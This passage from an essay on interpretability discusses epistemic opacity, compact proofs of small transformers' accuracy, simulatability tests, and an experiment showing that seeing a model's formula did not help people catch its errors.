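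An arithmetic trace of a large network is unsurveyable for the same reason. A person can check any line but can't take in the whole. Tymoczko worried about the grounds for believing a theorem, whereas nobody who has watched a network output "Berlin" doubts that it did. The person reading the trace wants to know why it did, and even a trace short enough to survey may not tell them, as with the child who fills in the twelve lines of the exclusive-or trace.

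Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, introduced the term *epistemic opacity* for a related problem with computer simulations. In his 2009 definition, a process is opaque to a person whenever they do not know everything about it that is relevant to what they are trying to learn. It is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes such knowledge impossible.

Opacity in this sense can change as people learn more, and also depends on which facts are relevant. A forward pass through a large language model is essentially opaque to any human if every multiplication is relevant, but if only the steps of a recovered procedure are relevant, the same network might become transparent once someone finds that procedure. Explanatory Optimism amounts to the hope that networks are only temporarily opaque.

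### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Someone who understands how a network works should be able to establish facts about it without running it on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) made this idea measurable in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tried to prove that small networks were accurate and studied how understanding the networks affected the length of the proofs.

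They trained 151 one-layer transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and return the largest. On average, the networks were right for 99.92 per cent of the 16.8 million possible sequences. In the simple procedure they recovered, attention gives much more weight to larger numbers, and the network copies whatever it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so for 20, 21, 22 and 23, about 71 per cent of the attention goes to 23 and 21 per cent to 22.

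Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overstates a network's accuracy with a record of that calculation for a particular network. The record is far longer than the argument, so Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by the number of operations in the record.

The brute-force proof runs the network on every sequence. A shorter one, the cubic proof, relies on attention computing a weighted average. To cover the sequence 3, 17, 40, 25, it checks simpler sequences such as 3, 3, 40, 25 and 17, 17, 40, 25, which contain at most three different numbers. If the network is right about all the simpler sequences, it must also be right about the original, which is a mixture of them. Sub-cubic proofs are shorter still. They use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number, which lets them treat many small numbers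 together.

Wherever a proof leaves something unexplained, it uses the worst possible values, so a mistaken interpretation can weaken the guarantee but can't make it false. The table gives average results for some of the 102 strategies, with operation counts rounded to powers of two. The last column shows how long a person would take to do the calculation at one operation a second without a break.

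| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations | Time by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | 2<sup>47</sup> | 4.5 million years |
| Cubic | 95.3% | 2<sup>25</sup> | 1 year |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | 2<sup>21</sup> | 24 days |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2<sup>21</sup> | 24 days |
| Sub-cubic, with the crudest shortcuts for attention | 28.3% | 2<sup>21</sup> | 24 days |

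Proof length alone cannot measure understanding, because an empty proof is the shortest possible but guarantees only that accuracy is at least zero. The comparison also has to include the accuracy each proof guarantees. The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than the brute-force proof, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower.

The averaging trick shows how knowing a network's structure can help a proof. Suppose one quantity is 5 in case A and 1 in case B, while another is 1 in case A and 5 in case B. Their sum is always 6. A proof that takes the worst value of each separately can guarantee a sum of only 1 + 1 = 2. If the proof first moves the part that depends on the case from the second quantity to the first, it can guarantee 6. In the networks, a trick of this kind doubled the guaranteed accuracy without making the proof noticeably longer.

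Gross and colleagues also counted how many numbers someone would still need to know to describe a network's behaviour fully, assuming the interpretation was correct. The count was about a billion for the brute-force proof and between 4,000 and 16,000 for the other proofs, with shorter proofs tending to leave fewer. Some proofs treated attention as depending only on the size of the numbers. Among these, the guarantee was better for networks in which this was closer to the truth, so a more faithful interpretation gave a better proof even at the same length.

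The main difficulty was small errors that seemed to have no structure. If a calculation multiplies four quantities, each of which may be 10 per cent too high, a worst-case proof has to allow for a result 46 per cent too high. In practice the errors may largely cancel, but the proof can't use this unless someone explains why. Some strategies guaranteed an accuracy of only about 0.0003 per cent. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable reason why such errors don't build up, which is another reason to doubt the strong form of Explanatory Optimism.

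A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do, such as "return the largest number" rather than "give helpful answers". The proofs did not lead to any new insight into these networks, so they are better evidence that shorter proofs require understanding than that shorter proofs provide it.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation, regardless of how researchers found it. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), studies that followed the original work on compact proofs have obtained meaningful guarantees for networks that do modular addition and related operations, and more detailed explanations gave better guarantees. But people have had to write these proofs by hand, which is the main obstacle to using the method on larger models.

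*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) automates a related task, searching image networks for circuits that provably agree with the whole network over a continuous region of inputs, such as every picture that differs only slightly from a given one. This guarantee is much stronger than agreement on a sample of test pictures, but someone still has to work out what the circuit does.

### What people do with a transparent model

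Researchers can also measure understanding by giving people an explanation and testing them. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) describes two common tests. In *forward simulation*, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person also sees the original output and predicts the output for a changed input. Some researchers now use language models instead of people, but according to the paper's subtitle, these models can bypass the explanation.

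People's opinions of an explanation are not a good substitute for such tests. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) tested five methods of explaining models and found clear improvements for only two, each in only some of the tests. Users' ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones would help.

Even people who can predict a model's output may not notice when that output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two facts about an apartment (its floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the model's formula, and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were the same for everyone, so any difference in behaviour had to come from the model's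 presentation.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for an apartment's price, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-input formula were clearly the best at predicting the model. However, they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-input model with a hidden formula. Following them more closely would have made their estimates for ordinary apartments more accurate, because the model's estimates were better than theirs.

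The researchers also included an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised the prediction by $700,000. Participants who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than those who could not, even though they could see where the extra $700,000 came from. The second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, had the same result.

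Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the numbers in the formula distracted people from the odd layout. Predicting the model's inflated price correctly may also have made people's own estimates worse, because they had that figure in front of them and may have stayed close to it.

The later experiments fit this explanation. In the third, participants estimated every price before they knew about the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the model's mistakes. In the fourth, some participants saw a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The formula again made participants do worse if they didn't see the message, but it made no significant difference if they did.

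The experiments tested members of the public on one kind of model, so experts might behave differently. The researchers themselves found the formula useful for catching errors. They chose the unusual apartments by noticing how much the formula added for each bathroom, which would have been harder if it were hidden. But they were looking for a way to make the model fail, while the participants were trying to price apartments.

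### Criteria that come apart

An account of a system might count as giving understanding because it is brief, because a person can survey the steps behind an output, because it predicts new cases, or because it shows what changing part of the system would do. These four properties often occur together, but none guarantees the others. The table applies them to five accounts.

| Account | Brief | Surveyable | Predicts new cases | Guides intervention |
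|---|---|---|---|---|
| The training program of a network that learned a game from its own play | Yes | No | No | No |
| The instructions for tree search at tic-tac-toe, with 10,000 simulated games per move | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An experienced opponent's sense of how a program plays | No | No | Yes | No |
| The school method, as an account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
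| The two-input formula for apartment prices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The training program's only merit is that it is short. A person who has read it can't work out in any realistic amount of time what the network will play or which weights to change.

Tree search at tic-tac-toe lacks only surveyability, because nobody can take in the 10,000 simulated games behind a single move. Someone who knows the method can still predict that the program will block an opponent who is about to win, and that it will start to make mistakes if an engineer reduces the 10,000 games to ten.

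An opponent who has played the program hundreds of times may often predict its next move without being able to write down a rule or say what any part of the program does.

The school method of addition is short, a person can survey all of its steps, and it gives the same totals as the model. It fails as an account of the model's computation only when researchers intervene on the model. Nothing in the method corresponds to the model's features for numbers ending in 6, so it can't predict how the answer will change if researchers suppress those features.

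The price formula meets all four criteria. A person can learn it in a minute, check every step, apply it to a new apartment, and work out what would happen if each bathroom added $100,000 instead of $350,000. Yet people who could see the formula were more likely to accept an absurd price for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, until a message told them to look at the bathrooms.
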